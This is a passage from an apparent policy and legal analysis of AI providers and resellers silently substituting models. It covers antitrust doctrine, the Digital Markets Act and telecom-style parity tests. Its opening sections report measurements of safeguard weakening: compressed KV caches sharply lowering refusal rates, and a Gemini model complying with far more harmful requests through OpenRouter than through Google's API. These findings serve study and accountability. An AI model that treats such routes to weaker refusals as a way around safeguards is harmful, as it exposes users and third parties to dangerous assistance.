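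Sellers also add different filters to the same model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default when it serves OpenAI's GPT-5 models, while OpenAI's own API does not apply that filter. A company that moves its app from Azure to OpenAI therefore loses the default filter even though the model is the same. Both sellers have named the model correctly, and a careful buyer could have known about the difference because the Azure filter is documented.

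Even the way a host manages computer memory can affect refusals. While a model writes, it keeps a working record of the conversation, called the KV cache, which a host can compress to save memory without changing the model's weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured the effect on 320 harmful requests. Gemma 2 9B refused 72.8% of them without compression, 73.1% with the cache compressed to 4 bits, and only 13.4% at 2 bits. Llama 3.1 8B refused 65.3% without compression, slightly more at 3 bits, and 34.7% at 2 bits. Two bits is an extreme setting, and the results at 8 bits were close to those without compression in every model.

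### One Gemini name, two routes

In June 2026, a researcher working alone tested whether a model's safeguards held across different access routes. The researcher sent the same 100 harmful requests to gemini-3.1-pro-preview through Google's own API and through OpenRouter, at the same time and with the same instructions and settings. Eleven AI models from different developers judged the answers. By their median verdict, the system behind OpenRouter complied with 57% of the requests and the one behind Google's API with 12%. All eleven judges found more compliance through OpenRouter.

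Several checks make a simple mistake unlikely. A second run three days later produced a similar gap, and the gap disappeared when the researcher sent both halves of the comparison through OpenRouter. Turning off Google's optional content filter made almost no difference, so the filter does not explain Google's lower figure. Both routes refused nearly all of the most dangerous requests, and almost all the disagreement concerned less severe ones.

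OpenRouter's responses carried a dated version name, which should refer to a fixed version of the model. Under that name, the share of harmful requests answered fell from 57% to 19% over twelve days, with readings of 57%, 35% and 39% in between. These figures come from a simpler automatic count and a single run on each date, so they show that the share fell but not exactly how it changed over time.

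OpenRouter also let the researcher choose between two routes, which it labeled as different Google services. On June 23, one complied with 27% of the requests and the other with 2%, again by the simpler count, and both returned the same dated version name. This suggests an innocent explanation for the fall, namely that OpenRouter had begun to send more requests to the stricter service. If a share ε went there, the overall rate would be

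27(1 − ε) + 2ε = 27 − 25ε percent.

A rate of 19% would need ε = 0.32, which is quite possible. But the formula gives at most 27%, so a change in the mix cannot explain the earlier 57% unless one of the services also changed or OpenRouter was using another route.

The test does not show that the weights differed, because a hidden instruction could have produced the gap with identical weights. The researcher could not see what OpenRouter passed on to Google, and relied on OpenRouter to report which Google service answered. In 73% of the refusals from Google's own API, the model cited a strict rule about refusing that the researcher had not sent. This hints at a hidden instruction from Google, though the model may have made the rule up.

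The result also covers only one model name and one gateway. Of the 100 decisions through OpenRouter, 36 changed between the first two runs, although the total stayed at 57. Part of the gap depended on how the researcher framed the test, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use. The researcher did not measure general ability either, so it is unclear whether the more compliant system was less capable, equally capable or more capable.

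The difference is still serious for developers, because someone who had tested the model through Google and then bought it through OpenRouter could have received a system with much weaker refusals under the same name. It is less clear whether anyone made a substitution, which would depend on what safeguards the developer had reason to expect from OpenRouter and whether Google, OpenRouter or both had caused the difference.

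### Evidence about providers

The evidence here includes no well-documented case of a major provider silently serving a system with weaker safeguards. The switches that Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged were mostly meant to reduce risk. The identity checks on unofficial resellers are much better evidence of substitution, but the safety scores for those resellers are mixed. The Gemini test found the largest difference in safeguards on a commercial model but did not establish who was responsible.

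Comparisons of ordinary hosts tend to measure capability, so they do not show whether a replacement has weaker safeguards. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) tested hosts of the same open models on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Most performed about equally well, but some scored far below the rest on one test and close to them on another. A host that did well on all three could still have weak refusals, as Kadadekar's compressed models did.

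The lack of a proven case is also weak evidence that providers keep their safeguards in place, because outsiders can rarely check. Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documents and APIs of nine developers. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering an API request was the one the developer had evaluated. Only Anthropic named a fixed, callable version in its safety report, but some of the report's figures came from other versions, including ones with the safeguards removed.

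## Whether a model provider counts as an essential facility

Outsiders could check much more if the law made providers treat customers alike and record how they route requests. Competition law usually imposes such duties only on firms with substantial market power. Courts in the United States and the European Union set different conditions for imposing them, and differ most on cases where a firm grants access but serves its rivals badly, which would include many model substitutions.

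### The American cases

In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), a group of railroads had bought up the bridges, ferry and terminals for crossing the Mississippi at St. Louis. No other railroad could enter or pass through the city without using them. The Supreme Court let the group continue, but ordered it to admit other railroads as owners and to serve any that stayed outside on nearly equal terms. The Court never used the phrase "essential facility", but later courts traced the doctrine to this case.

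A federal appeals court set out the usual test for an essential facility in *MCI v. AT&T* (1983). MCI sold long-distance calls and needed AT&T's local lines to reach its customers. To win, it had to show that a monopolist controlled the facility, that a competitor could not practically or reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist had refused to let the competitor use it, and that sharing it was feasible.

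*Aspen Skiing* (1985) reached a similar result without relying on the doctrine. For years, a company that owned three of Aspen's four ski areas had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at the retail price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the company because the jury could conclude that the company had given up profitable sales to hurt a competitor.

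The Supreme Court took a narrower view of the duty to share in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A telecommunications statute required Verizon to share its local network in New York, and a customer of one rival alleged that Verizon filled rivals' orders worse than its own. The Court found no antitrust claim. It placed *Aspen Skiing* at or near the outer limit of liability. It also said it had never recognized the essential facilities doctrine, and it declined to either adopt or reject it. The Court reasoned that forced sharing could discourage investment and require judges to supervise prices and terms.

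*Trinko* is the closest of these cases to model substitution because Verizon had not refused access. An app maker that received a weaker model than the provider gave its own app would have much the same complaint and would probably lose for the same reasons.

### The European cases

Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty forbids dominant firms from abusing their position. In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice said that a refusal would be an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the smaller publisher, had no objective justification, and concerned a service that was indispensable to the smaller publisher's business. The smaller publisher could use the post, shops and kiosks, even if they served it less well. It also had to show that a second network would be unprofitable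 even for a publisher with a circulation as large as its rival's, not just for one of its own size.

Most firms that depend on another company's AI model would fail the essential-facility test in *Bronner*. It is not enough that a start-up cannot afford to train a frontier model. The start-up would have to show that a company of the provider's own size could not train one either, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all done so.

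The *Google Shopping* judgment of September 2024 concerned Google's practice of showing its own price-comparison service prominently in search results and pushing rival services down. The Court held that the *Bronner* conditions did not apply, because Google had given rivals access to its search results but discriminated against them there. It also said that a dominant firm may sometimes favor its own products lawfully, so a regulator still has to show harm to competition.

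In February 2025, the Court went further in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to make it work with an Italian app for finding and booking electric car chargers. The Court ruled that a refusal can be an abuse even if the platform is not indispensable, as long as the owner built it for other firms to use as well and access would make the app more attractive to consumers. Google could justify a refusal if access would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible. Otherwise, it had to do the necessary work within a reasonable time and could charge for it.

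These two rulings make European law much more favorable to a customer who receives a substitute model. A model API exists for outside developers to build on, so it fits the Android Auto ruling well. If the provider serves a weaker model to rivals than to its own apps, *Google Shopping* is the natural precedent. But both rulings apply only to dominant firms.

### Market shares and the cost of switching

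European courts presume dominance at a market share of 50% or more. Under a well-known American guideline from the 1945 *Alcoa* case, a 90% share is enough for a monopoly, 60% or 64% is doubtful, and 33% is too little.

No frontier developer clearly reaches these levels across the whole market. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (December 2025) that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI's share had been 50% in 2023. Because shares have changed quickly and the estimate is a year old, current shares may be different.

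Defining the market more narrowly could change the answer. Menlo put Anthropic's share of coding at 54%, enough for the European presumption of dominance if coding models form a separate market. Competition authorities often test a proposed market by asking whether a single seller of all its products could profitably raise prices by 5% or 10%. If enough programmers would switch to a general model to make the increase unprofitable, the market is wider than coding models. That seems likely, since the leading general models all write code.

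The effort of switching is harder to measure. The technical step is often small, since a developer who buys through a gateway can choose another supplier's model by changing a name in the request. Testing takes more work. The company behind the laboratory app would have to rewrite its instructions for the new model and check again that it handled questions about toxins safely. A hospital or bank might also need a new internal approval. This effort can make a customer put up with a somewhat worse service, but it falls well short of making one supplier indispensable.

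Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, further weaken the case that a model provider is an essential facility. The best of them are only a few months behind the best closed models, so a firm that loses access to a closed model can run a fairly recent substitute on rented computers, which is good enough for many products. A coding assistant that competes on having the best model may lose customers within weeks, but under *Bronner* a facility is not essential just because the alternatives are less attractive.

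### Windsurf

In the best-known case of a developer withdrawing a model from a competitor, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude in June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for $3 billion. Windsurf's coding assistant relied heavily on Claude and competed with Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code. DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude* quotes Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, as saying that the company had "less than five days of notice" and lost nearly all its capacity for the Claude 3 models.

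Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan publicly confirmed that reports of OpenAI's takeover of Windsurf were the main reason for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude, and he called the idea of selling Claude to OpenAI "odd" (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025). He said Anthropic was also short of computing capacity and wanted to keep what it had for lasting partnerships. Nobody had confirmed the purchase at that point, and van Klinken (2025) noted in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* that Windsurf was still an independent company as far as the public knew.

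Windsurf had alternatives when Anthropic cut its access to Claude. Particle News' *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s Claude access following OpenAI acquisition reports* says that Windsurf's users could still reach Claude with their own Anthropic account key, and that Windsurf promoted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a reduced rate. OpenAI's takeover then fell through. Cognition, another maker of coding tools, bought Windsurf in July 2025 and announced that Windsurf again had full access to the latest Claude models.

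Under the four-part American test, Windsurf's position was much weaker than MCI's:

| Requirement | AT&T's local lines | Claude in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A monopolist controls the facility | Yes | No, since OpenAI and Google sold competing models |
| The competitor cannot reasonably duplicate it | Yes, since a second local network was impractical | Doubtful, since Windsurf could buy other models |
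| The monopolist denies access | Yes | Mostly, but users could bring their own keys |
| Sharing is feasible | Yes | Disputed, since Anthropic said it lacked capacity |

*Aspen Skiing* seems a closer precedent, because Anthropic also ended an existing business relationship with a firm that was willing to pay. But the ski company refused to sell to its rival even at retail, while Anthropic went on selling Claude to Windsurf's users. It is also hard to show that Anthropic gave up any profit, because a firm that is short of computers can sell the same capacity to someone else.

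In Europe, Windsurf could have argued that Anthropic had built its API for other firms and that Claude made Windsurf's product more attractive. Windsurf would first have needed to prove that Anthropic was dominant, probably by persuading a court that coding models were a separate market. Anthropic would then have needed a justification, and a real shortage of capacity would have been a better one than reluctance to supply a competitor's future subsidiary.

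Cutting off a customer is harsher than secretly giving them a worse model, but it is easier to detect. Mohan knew within days that Windsurf had lost access to Claude. If Anthropic had instead kept accepting Windsurf's requests and answered them with an older model, Windsurf might have blamed its own software.

### Cognitive infrastructure

Besanson and Celani wrote their proposal for cases in which a strict test of indispensability would fail. They call a model service "cognitive infrastructure" if it meets three conditions:

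- **Costly substitution:** Other firms' products rely on the service, and switching would require substantial re-engineering and retesting, or would measurably worsen cost, quality or legal compliance.
- **Vertical incentives:** The firm or small group of firms that controls the service also sells products that compete with those of its customers.
- **Capacity to discriminate:** The controller can make rivals' products worse or more expensive without changing its list price, for example through delays, missing features or an older version of the model.

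Besanson and Celani justify the lower bar with an economic theory known as raising rivals' costs. A supplier can gain from making a competitor slightly worse without driving it out of business. Suppose a provider sells its model to a rival coding app and quietly weakens it, so that some users leave the rival. Let *w* be the provider's profit from each departing user's use of the model, *r* its profit from a user of its own app, and *d* the share of departing users who move to that app. If the others move to apps that use a different developer's model, weakening the service pays when

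d × r > w.

If the provider makes $4 a month on each user it supplies through the rival and $20 on each user of its own app, it gains from cutting off the rival when more than a fifth of the departing users switch to its app. Strong competition from other apps lowers *d* and makes the tactic less attractive. A shortage of computing power makes it more attractive, because the provider can resell the freed capacity and so loses less than *w*. The two explanations for the Windsurf decision are therefore difficult to separate, because the shortage was a legitimate reason to choose among customers and also reduced the profit lost by dropping a competitor.

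Most frontier developers would meet the conditions on incentives and discrimination. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell apps alongside their APIs, and any firm that runs a model can change what it serves. Whether a developer qualifies therefore depends mostly on how difficult it must be to substitute another model. Besanson and Celani don't specify a threshold, and a business that must retest a medical or legal product could easily show that switching takes substantial work. Several competing developers could qualify at once without any of them being dominant.

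Under the proposal, a provider that meets the basic definition has these duties only if it also meets three further conditions. Many products must depend on its service, the service must have kept a lasting lead over close substitutes, and the provider must have expanded into major products that compete with its customers'. A lasting lead is hard to show when rivals catch up within months, so a regulator that applied this condition strictly might exempt most of the firms that the basic definition covers.

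The paper accepts that American courts are reluctant to order firms to deal with competitors, and cites *Trinko* as a limit. Its definition is a proposal for regulators or legislators, so a customer could not base a lawsuit on it today.

### The argument that the market is contestable

In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) argues that regulators are trying to prevent harm that may never occur. Model developers usually work with more than one large technology company, so no single partner can easily shut out the others. The large companies also compete with one another at every level, from chips to finished apps, and with specialists at particular levels.

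Barnett also cites earlier digital markets. Nokia and BlackBerry seemed unbeatable in mobile phones until the iPhone and Android displaced them within a few years. Microsoft Office lost much of its lead to Google's free applications. The fall in OpenAI's share of business spending and the number of firms that have built competitive models since 2022 both fit this pattern. Barnett has the stronger argument on whether any provider is an essential facility.

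His evidence is less relevant to how a developer treats the firms that buy its model, because the article mainly examines partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI. A start-up can also fail long before a market leader loses its position. Nokia led mobile phones for more than a decade, so its eventual decline would have done little to help a firm that depended on it in the meantime.

Competition may also fail to prevent substitution, because customers discipline a supplier by leaving when its service gets worse, and they can easily miss a hidden substitution. Providers can compete hard on price and advertised quality while facing almost no pressure on hidden quality. This is a good reason for disclosure rules, but it applies equally to small providers because it does not depend on market power.

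### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) avoids some of these problems because regulators do not have to prove an abuse in each case. The Commission designates a large platform as a "gatekeeper" for a particular service, and a fixed list of duties applies six months later. The service must belong to a category named in the act, such as search engines, operating systems, cloud computing or virtual assistants, and generative AI is not one of these categories. *Regulating artificial intelligence*, an analysis by the law firm Hausfeld, identifies two ways the act can still apply: an AI product may fall within an existing category, or a gatekeeper may build AI into a service that the Commission has already designated.

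The Commission considered changing this in its first review of the act. Some respondents asked for a new category covering AI models and chatbots, while gatekeepers and their allies urged caution. *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous ‘Taxonomy Trap’* (Peters, 2026) presented a study for the technology industry's lobby group CCIA that favored ordinary competition law. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published on April 28, concluded that the act was fit for purpose and needed no amendment. The Commission said it would further assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants.

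According to the accompanying staff document, the European Commission had received no notification of a virtual assistant that met the numerical thresholds. It did not rule out a formal investigation into adding AI services as a category. It also noted that it can place a limited set of duties on a firm whose position is not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be, a power it had never used. That power could be used on a fast-growing AI company, but only if its product fits a listed category.

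To meet the thresholds, a company needs annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years or a market value of at least €75 billion. Its service also needs at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years. ChatGPT now has more than enough monthly users. OpenAI reported 159 million in the EU over the six months to March 2026, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. That designation came under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates the risks of large online services and gives competitors no right of access.

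Even a designation under the EU's Digital Markets Act might do little for an app maker that buys a model through an API. The act's duty to offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms covers app stores, search engines and social networks. Its duties for virtual assistants mainly require providers to let other services work with the assistant and to rank them fairly. A travel company could benefit if OpenAI had to treat the company's booking service like its own in ChatGPT. But those duties would not require OpenAI to tell a developer which model had answered a request.

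The closest candidates for new duties are cloud companies. On June 25, the European Commission said that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should probably become gatekeepers, although neither met the numerical thresholds (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). The Commission cited high switching costs and said that AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor in choosing a cloud provider. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a decision was in draft. *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not named them by December 6.

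Both companies sell other developers' models through their clouds, so a designation could give an intermediary duties that the developer does not have. It is uncertain how far those duties would cover the models themselves. The Commission is separately studying whether the act's existing duties suit cloud services.

Other European decisions on AI have mostly concerned the channels through which assistants reach users. Meta had banned rival assistants from WhatsApp and then introduced fees. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission ordered Meta to restore the earlier terms for up to three years while it investigates, and rejected Meta's argument that the assistants did not need WhatsApp. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* describes binding measures of July 16, 2026, that specify how Google must open Android to AI assistants. In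 both cases, AI developers gain access to another company's platform.

The European Commission can enforce equal treatment under the act once it has designated a service. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google Search still ranked Google's own shopping, flight, train and hotel services more favorably than others. The Commission opened that investigation in March 2024 and took more than two years to reach the decision. That is quick compared with the seven years between the original *Google Shopping* fine and the final judgment, but slow compared with how quickly developers replace their models.

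### Who would owe a duty today

No frontier developer would clearly owe its API customers equal treatment or a record of routing under these laws in December 2026. In the United States, an essential facilities claim fails because there are too many competing suppliers, and *Trinko* makes it difficult to sue even a monopolist over poor service. In Europe, any developer that a court or the Commission found dominant would owe the duty without a new law. Anthropic is the most plausible target because of its position in coding, but only if the market is defined narrowly.

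Essential facilities law protects firms that compete with the facility's owner, so even a successful case would help only some customers. Windsurf competed with Anthropic, as did some of the AI developers to whom Anthropic had planned to give weaker answers in Fable 5. The technician who asks about a toxin sample does not compete with Anthropic, and neither does a hospital that gets an answer from a fallback model.

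Resellers are even further from meeting the legal tests. A small gateway does not control the model it sells, and a new competitor needs little more than an account with a developer and some relay software. Most customers can switch to another gateway or buy from the developer directly. Customers who cannot buy directly may feel they need a reseller, but they have many to choose from.

Besanson and Celani's definition of cognitive infrastructure would not cover most resellers either. Resellers can discriminate, but the definition requires vertical incentives, which an independent gateway usually lacks because it sells no app that competes with its customers. The DMA's thresholds also exclude all but the largest companies.

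A law aimed at powerful firms would therefore miss the unofficial resellers, which have the worst record. Laws against misdescribing goods or services apply whether or not the seller has market power, so they suit these resellers better.

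## What a non-discrimination duty compares and which substitutions it catches

If a model provider had a duty to treat its customers equally, someone would still have to check compliance by comparing how it serves different customers. The result would depend on which customers count as similar, what the checker measures and which differences the provider may justify.

### Similar customers and permitted differences

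Lawyers call two customers "similarly situated" when the seller has no good reason to treat them differently. In the mountain town with one broadband cable, the rival and the owner's retail business are similarly situated if they order the same kind of line on the same street. A line to a farmhouse an hour up the valley is a poor comparison, because repairs there take longer whichever company serves it.

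A fair comparison of a model provider's customers has to allow for any differences in the service level they pay for, the region they send requests from and the volume they buy. The most useful comparison is usually between an outside app and a competing app that the provider owns, because the provider gains most from treating those two unequally.

Providers' contracts could weaken a non-discrimination duty. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's commercial terms, which forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service" without approval. Google and OpenAI also prohibit the development of competing models. A provider could argue that a rival in breach of its contract is not similarly situated to a customer who complies. If a regulator accepted this argument, the duty would not protect the provider's competitors,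 though it would still protect other customers.

Courts have worked out the non-discrimination part of FRAND mostly in patent disputes. A phone maker cannot comply with a standard such as 5G without using many patented inventions, so the standards body ETSI asks patent owners to promise licenses on FRAND terms. In *Unwired Planet v. Huawei* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that this promise requires the owner to offer everyone a rate that reflects the value of the patents, without adjusting it for the particular licensee. The promise does not entitle every licensee to the lowest rate the owner has ever accepted.

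Non-discrimination cases mainly compare prices and other contract terms. This works for patents because a license is only permission to use an invention, and the owner cannot later deliver a worse invention to a rival. But a model provider can sign the same contract with two app makers, charge them the same price, and then answer one app's requests with a smaller model. Comparing the contracts would not reveal the substitution.

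A FRAND promise may also not bind intermediaries. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2026) argued this before the UK Supreme Court in *Tesla v. Avanci*, which concerns a platform that licenses many owners' patents as a package. Avanci owns none of the patents and never made the promise, so in ICLE's view a court cannot make it offer a FRAND rate. A majority of the Court of Appeal had taken the same position. ICLE added that Tesla could still ask each patent owner for a separate license. By the same reasoning, a developer's FRAND promise would not bind a reseller, and a dissatisfied customer would have to buy from the developer, which some customers of unofficial resellers cannot do.

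### How telecom regulators measured equal treatment

Telecom regulators had to compare the service firms received, and in Europe they developed two versions of the duty. Under equivalence of inputs, the network owner's retail business must order through the same systems as outside firms, on the same terms and timetable. Under equivalence of outputs, the owner may use different systems internally if outside firms get a comparable product. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 11 September 2013 on consistent non-discrimination obligations* (2013) also provided for key performance indicators, regular figures such as delivery and repair times that let a regulator compare the service the owner's retail business receives with the service its competitors receive.

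Equivalence of inputs would require an AI company's chatbot to use the same API as everyone else's products. The company could then hardly weaken the API without weakening its chatbot, although software that recognizes the chatbot's account could still treat it better. The rule would discourage the company from substituting a different model for only some customers, but it would not reveal a substitution made for everyone. It can also be expensive, because the company may have to rebuild its internal systems. Eckhardt, in *Broadband Investment*, judged the approach suitable for preventing distortions of competition but wanted national regulators to decide whether it was proportionate.

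American regulators relied heavily on statistics. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, the regional Bell companies could enter the long-distance market only after opening their local networks to competitors. For example, they had to let competitors use the loop, the line between a customer's premises and the telephone company's central office (Wood and Sappington, *On the Design of Performance Measurement Plans*, 2004).

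The service also had to be "at least equal in quality to" what the company gave its own customers. *A Single, Powerful, Nonparametric Statistic for Continuous-data Telecommunications Parity Testing* (Opdyke, 2005) explains why access alone was not enough. If a Bell company took a day to install lines for its own customers but a week for a competitor's customers, nobody would switch to the competitor.

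Regulators therefore required monthly parity tests, which measure whether a company serves outside customers as well as it serves its own business. The tests covered figures such as the share of repairs finished on time, the number of faults on a line and the average installation time. A company that failed a test paid fines to its competitors and sometimes to the state. Fines could reach millions of dollars, and a company that kept failing could lose permission to sell long-distance service.

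For measurements such as installation time, three of the four major monitoring plans used a "modified t" test. It computes

t = (X_C − X_I) / (s_I × √(1/n_C + 1/n_I)),

where X_C is the average time for the competitor's customers, X_I the average for the Bell company's own customers, n_C and n_I the numbers of orders in the two groups, and s_I the standard deviation of the Bell company's own times, which measures how widely they vary. A large positive t means that the competitor's customers waited longer than chance would readily explain.

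The formula leaves out variation in the service that the competitor's customers receive. Suppose a Bell company repairs its own customers' lines in about 24 hours. It repairs half of the competitor's lines in 4 hours and the other half in 44. Both averages are 24 hours, so t is zero, even though half of the competitor's customers wait nearly two days. Experts had told regulators for years that the test would detect such differences. *Misuse of the 'modified' t statistic in regulatory telecommunications* (Opdyke, 2004) found that key claims in their testimony were false.

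A company could also hide a real difference in the averages by making service to its own customers more erratic, which raises s_I and lowers t. Opdyke's proposed replacement combines several tests of both average and variability, and corrects for the added chance of a false alarm from running more than one.

An audit of AI models could make the same mistake. A substitute might do better than the named model on easy questions and worse on hard ones, so that the averages match. The test would then show no difference, even though a customer who asks mostly hard questions would get a much worse service.

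Competitors also disagreed with the Bell companies about how strict the test should be. In a filing with the Florida PSC, the state's utility regulator, they argued for "balancing", which sets the threshold so that the risk of wrongly fining a company equals the risk of missing a real disparity. The filing also describes a 1998 order in which Louisiana's regulator made BellSouth give competitors the raw data behind its reports. Colin Mallows, a statistician at AT&T, then used some of the data to check how well the proposed test worked.

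*Parity* (Mallows, 2002) discusses the practical problems, including how finely to divide the data before comparing it. If a competitor's customers live mostly in a district with old cables, they will wait longer for repairs even if nobody discriminates against them. Comparing each district separately solves this, but leaves fewer orders in each comparison. Mallows also describes how difficult it is to do statistics when each side wants a particular answer.

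Some services, such as loops, had no retail equivalent because a Bell company did not sell them to itself. For these, regulators used a benchmark, a fixed standard such as completing 95% of orders within a set number of days. A company can fail a benchmark even if it gives everyone the same poor service.

### Making the supplier show that it has not discriminated

A customer who suspects discrimination rarely knows how the supplier treats others. The EU's Data Act addresses this for firms that must share data, such as a tractor maker whose machines produce data a repair company needs. Article 8(3), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, forbids a data holder from discriminating between "comparable categories of data recipients", including its own partner and linked enterprises. If a recipient makes a reasoned request, the holder must provide information showing that it has not discriminated.

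DATUREX's *Recital 45*, a copy of the act's accompanying text, explains why the data holder bears the burden of proof. Recipients do not see other firms' contracts, so they cannot easily tell whether their own terms are discriminatory. The holder may still justify different terms with objective reasons.

Article 8(3) does not cover the answers an AI model gives API customers. A similar rule for model providers would help an app maker whose results had suddenly become worse, because the app maker could demand evidence without first finding a comparable customer. But the provider would only have to show that it treated similar customers alike. Matching performance figures across those customers might be enough, even if the provider had switched the model for everyone.

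### Two versions of the duty for AI

Besanson and Celani's February 2026 proposal splits equal treatment into two duties. The first, parity in quality of service, bars a provider from giving its own products materially better service than it gives similarly situated outside customers. The second, a FRAND-style duty, requires a provider to offer similar buyers non-discriminatory terms, with a fast procedure for disputes.

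The parity test compares response times, error rates and how often the provider rejects a request because the customer has reached a quota. For response times, it uses high percentiles such as the 95th, which is the time within which 95% of requests finish. The test flags a difference of more than 15% that lasts over a rolling seven-day window, unless the provider has documented an objective reason. If 95% of requests from the provider's own app finish within 4 seconds, the limit for outside customers is 4.6 seconds.

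The auditor has to compare customers in the same region, on the same service level and with the same kind of request. Besanson and Celani also accept that the provider's app may be faster for legitimate reasons, such as running in the same building as the model. In an April 2026 follow-up paper, Besanson adds exceptions for abuse prevention, special compliance requirements and volume discounts. The paper suggests a tolerance of 10% to 15%. The theory supports allowing some tolerance but does not determine how much.

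The April paper also specifies that, under the FRAND duty, a provider could not charge competitors more than other customers, impose terms that handicap them, or retaliate against customers who also use another provider's models. A secret substitution might count as a handicap, but only if the competitor discovered it.

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a report for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes a statute that would ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers of a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model behind most AI apps. Ramzanali and Rajan based the wording on section 202 of the Communications Act of 1934, which has long applied to telephone companies. The draft lists the practices it covers, including access, speed, rate limits, reliability and "version availability of models".

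Because this draft mentions versions, it is more relevant to substitution than a test of speed alone would be. If a provider gave its own coding app the newest model and let competitors order only the previous one, it would clearly have treated them differently in version availability. Silent substitution is less clear, because competitors can still order the newest version from the price list. A court could reasonably hold that a version is not available to a customer who orders it and receives another, or that substitution is a discriminatory practice even though the draft does not list it.

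The ban extends to favoring customers that the provider owns, has invested in or partners with. Ramzanali and Rajan give the example of Harvey, a legal technology company that uses OpenAI's models and has received investment from OpenAI's startup fund. OpenAI has a reason to favor Harvey over other legal apps, although they do not report that it has done so. A separate clause would stop providers from favoring such firms when computing power is scarce.

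Providers could still charge more for faster or better service, as long as the service levels did not themselves discriminate unreasonably. The draft also has exceptions for foreign adversaries, legal obligations, and protection against malicious activity and security incidents. It sets no numerical threshold and prescribes no test, so a regulator or court would have to decide what to measure. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) restated the duty in May in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, and mentioned pricing, speed and quality of service but not versions.

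### When worse service for rivals pays

Besanson's April paper uses a mathematical model to work out when a provider would gain from serving its rivals worse. In the model, one provider runs an app and sells access to several identical rivals, while consumers choose among all the apps. The provider decides how good a service to give its own app, *q_U*, and each rival, *q_i*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference between them is

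q_U − q_i = (1/γ) × { α m_U s_U [(1 − s_U) + s] − pρη/q_i }.

The other symbols are:

- **α**: how much of an app's quality depends on the AI service, as opposed to the developer's own work
- **m_U**: the provider's profit margin on its own app
- **s_U** and **s**: the market shares of the provider's app and of each rival
- **p**: the price a rival pays for access
- **ρ**: the probability that a rival enters the market and buys access
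- **η**: how strongly that probability responds to service quality, as the percentage change in ρ when quality changes by 1%
- **γ**: how quickly the cost of providing better service rises

The equation comes from two separate decisions. The provider improves its own app's service until the extra profit no longer covers the extra cost, which gives

γq_U = α m_U s_U (1 − s_U).

For rivals, better service brings in more access fees but also draws consumers away from the provider's app, so

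γq_i = pρη/q_i − α m_U s_U s.

Subtracting the equation for rivals from the equation for the provider's app, and dividing by γ, gives the gap. Rivals therefore get worse service than the provider's app when

α m_U s_U [(1 − s_U) + s] > pρη/q_i.

The left side is what the provider gains by making its own app relatively better, and the right side is the access revenue it risks losing. Giving rivals worse service is more attractive to the provider when its app earns a high margin and depends heavily on the AI model, and less attractive when access is expensive or rivals leave easily.

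A gap does not by itself mean the provider has deliberately degraded its rivals' service. Suppose α is 0.8, γ is 1, the provider's app has 40% of the market and each rival has 10%. The model's pricing rule gives a margin of 1.67. With Besanson's baseline values for *p*, ρ and η, whose product is 0.0375, the provider's app gets a quality of 0.32 and each rival gets 0.17. If the provider ignored the competition between its app and its rivals when choosing the rivals' service, each rival would get 0.19. Most of the gap therefore comes from the better service the provider gives its own app, but a parity test measures only the total gap.

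The model also assumes that rivals observe the quality of service before deciding whether to enter. A silent substitution is hard to observe, so fewer rivals would respond to it, which amounts to a lower η. If η falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in the same example, the best quality for the provider to give its rivals drops from 0.17 to 0.06. Secrecy therefore strengthens the incentive to substitute, because the provider loses fewer paying customers when it lowers quality.

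Besanson's estimates for particular companies are much weaker than the general argument. The paper gives illustrative gaps of about 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI, but the equation cannot produce these figures from the listed values. Market shares add up to at most 1, so s_U[(1 − s_U) + s] is at most 0.5. With α at 0.80, a margin of 0.40 and γ at 1, Google's gap could not exceed 0.16 even if it risked no access revenue. OpenAI's could not exceed 0.19. The figures are therefore poor evidence that either company serves its rivals worse.

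### Switching requests for rivals or for everyone

Now suppose the named model answers 90% of test questions correctly and a cheaper substitute answers 70%. The provider secretly sends 20% of its rivals' requests to the substitute and always uses the named model for its own app. The rivals' accuracy is

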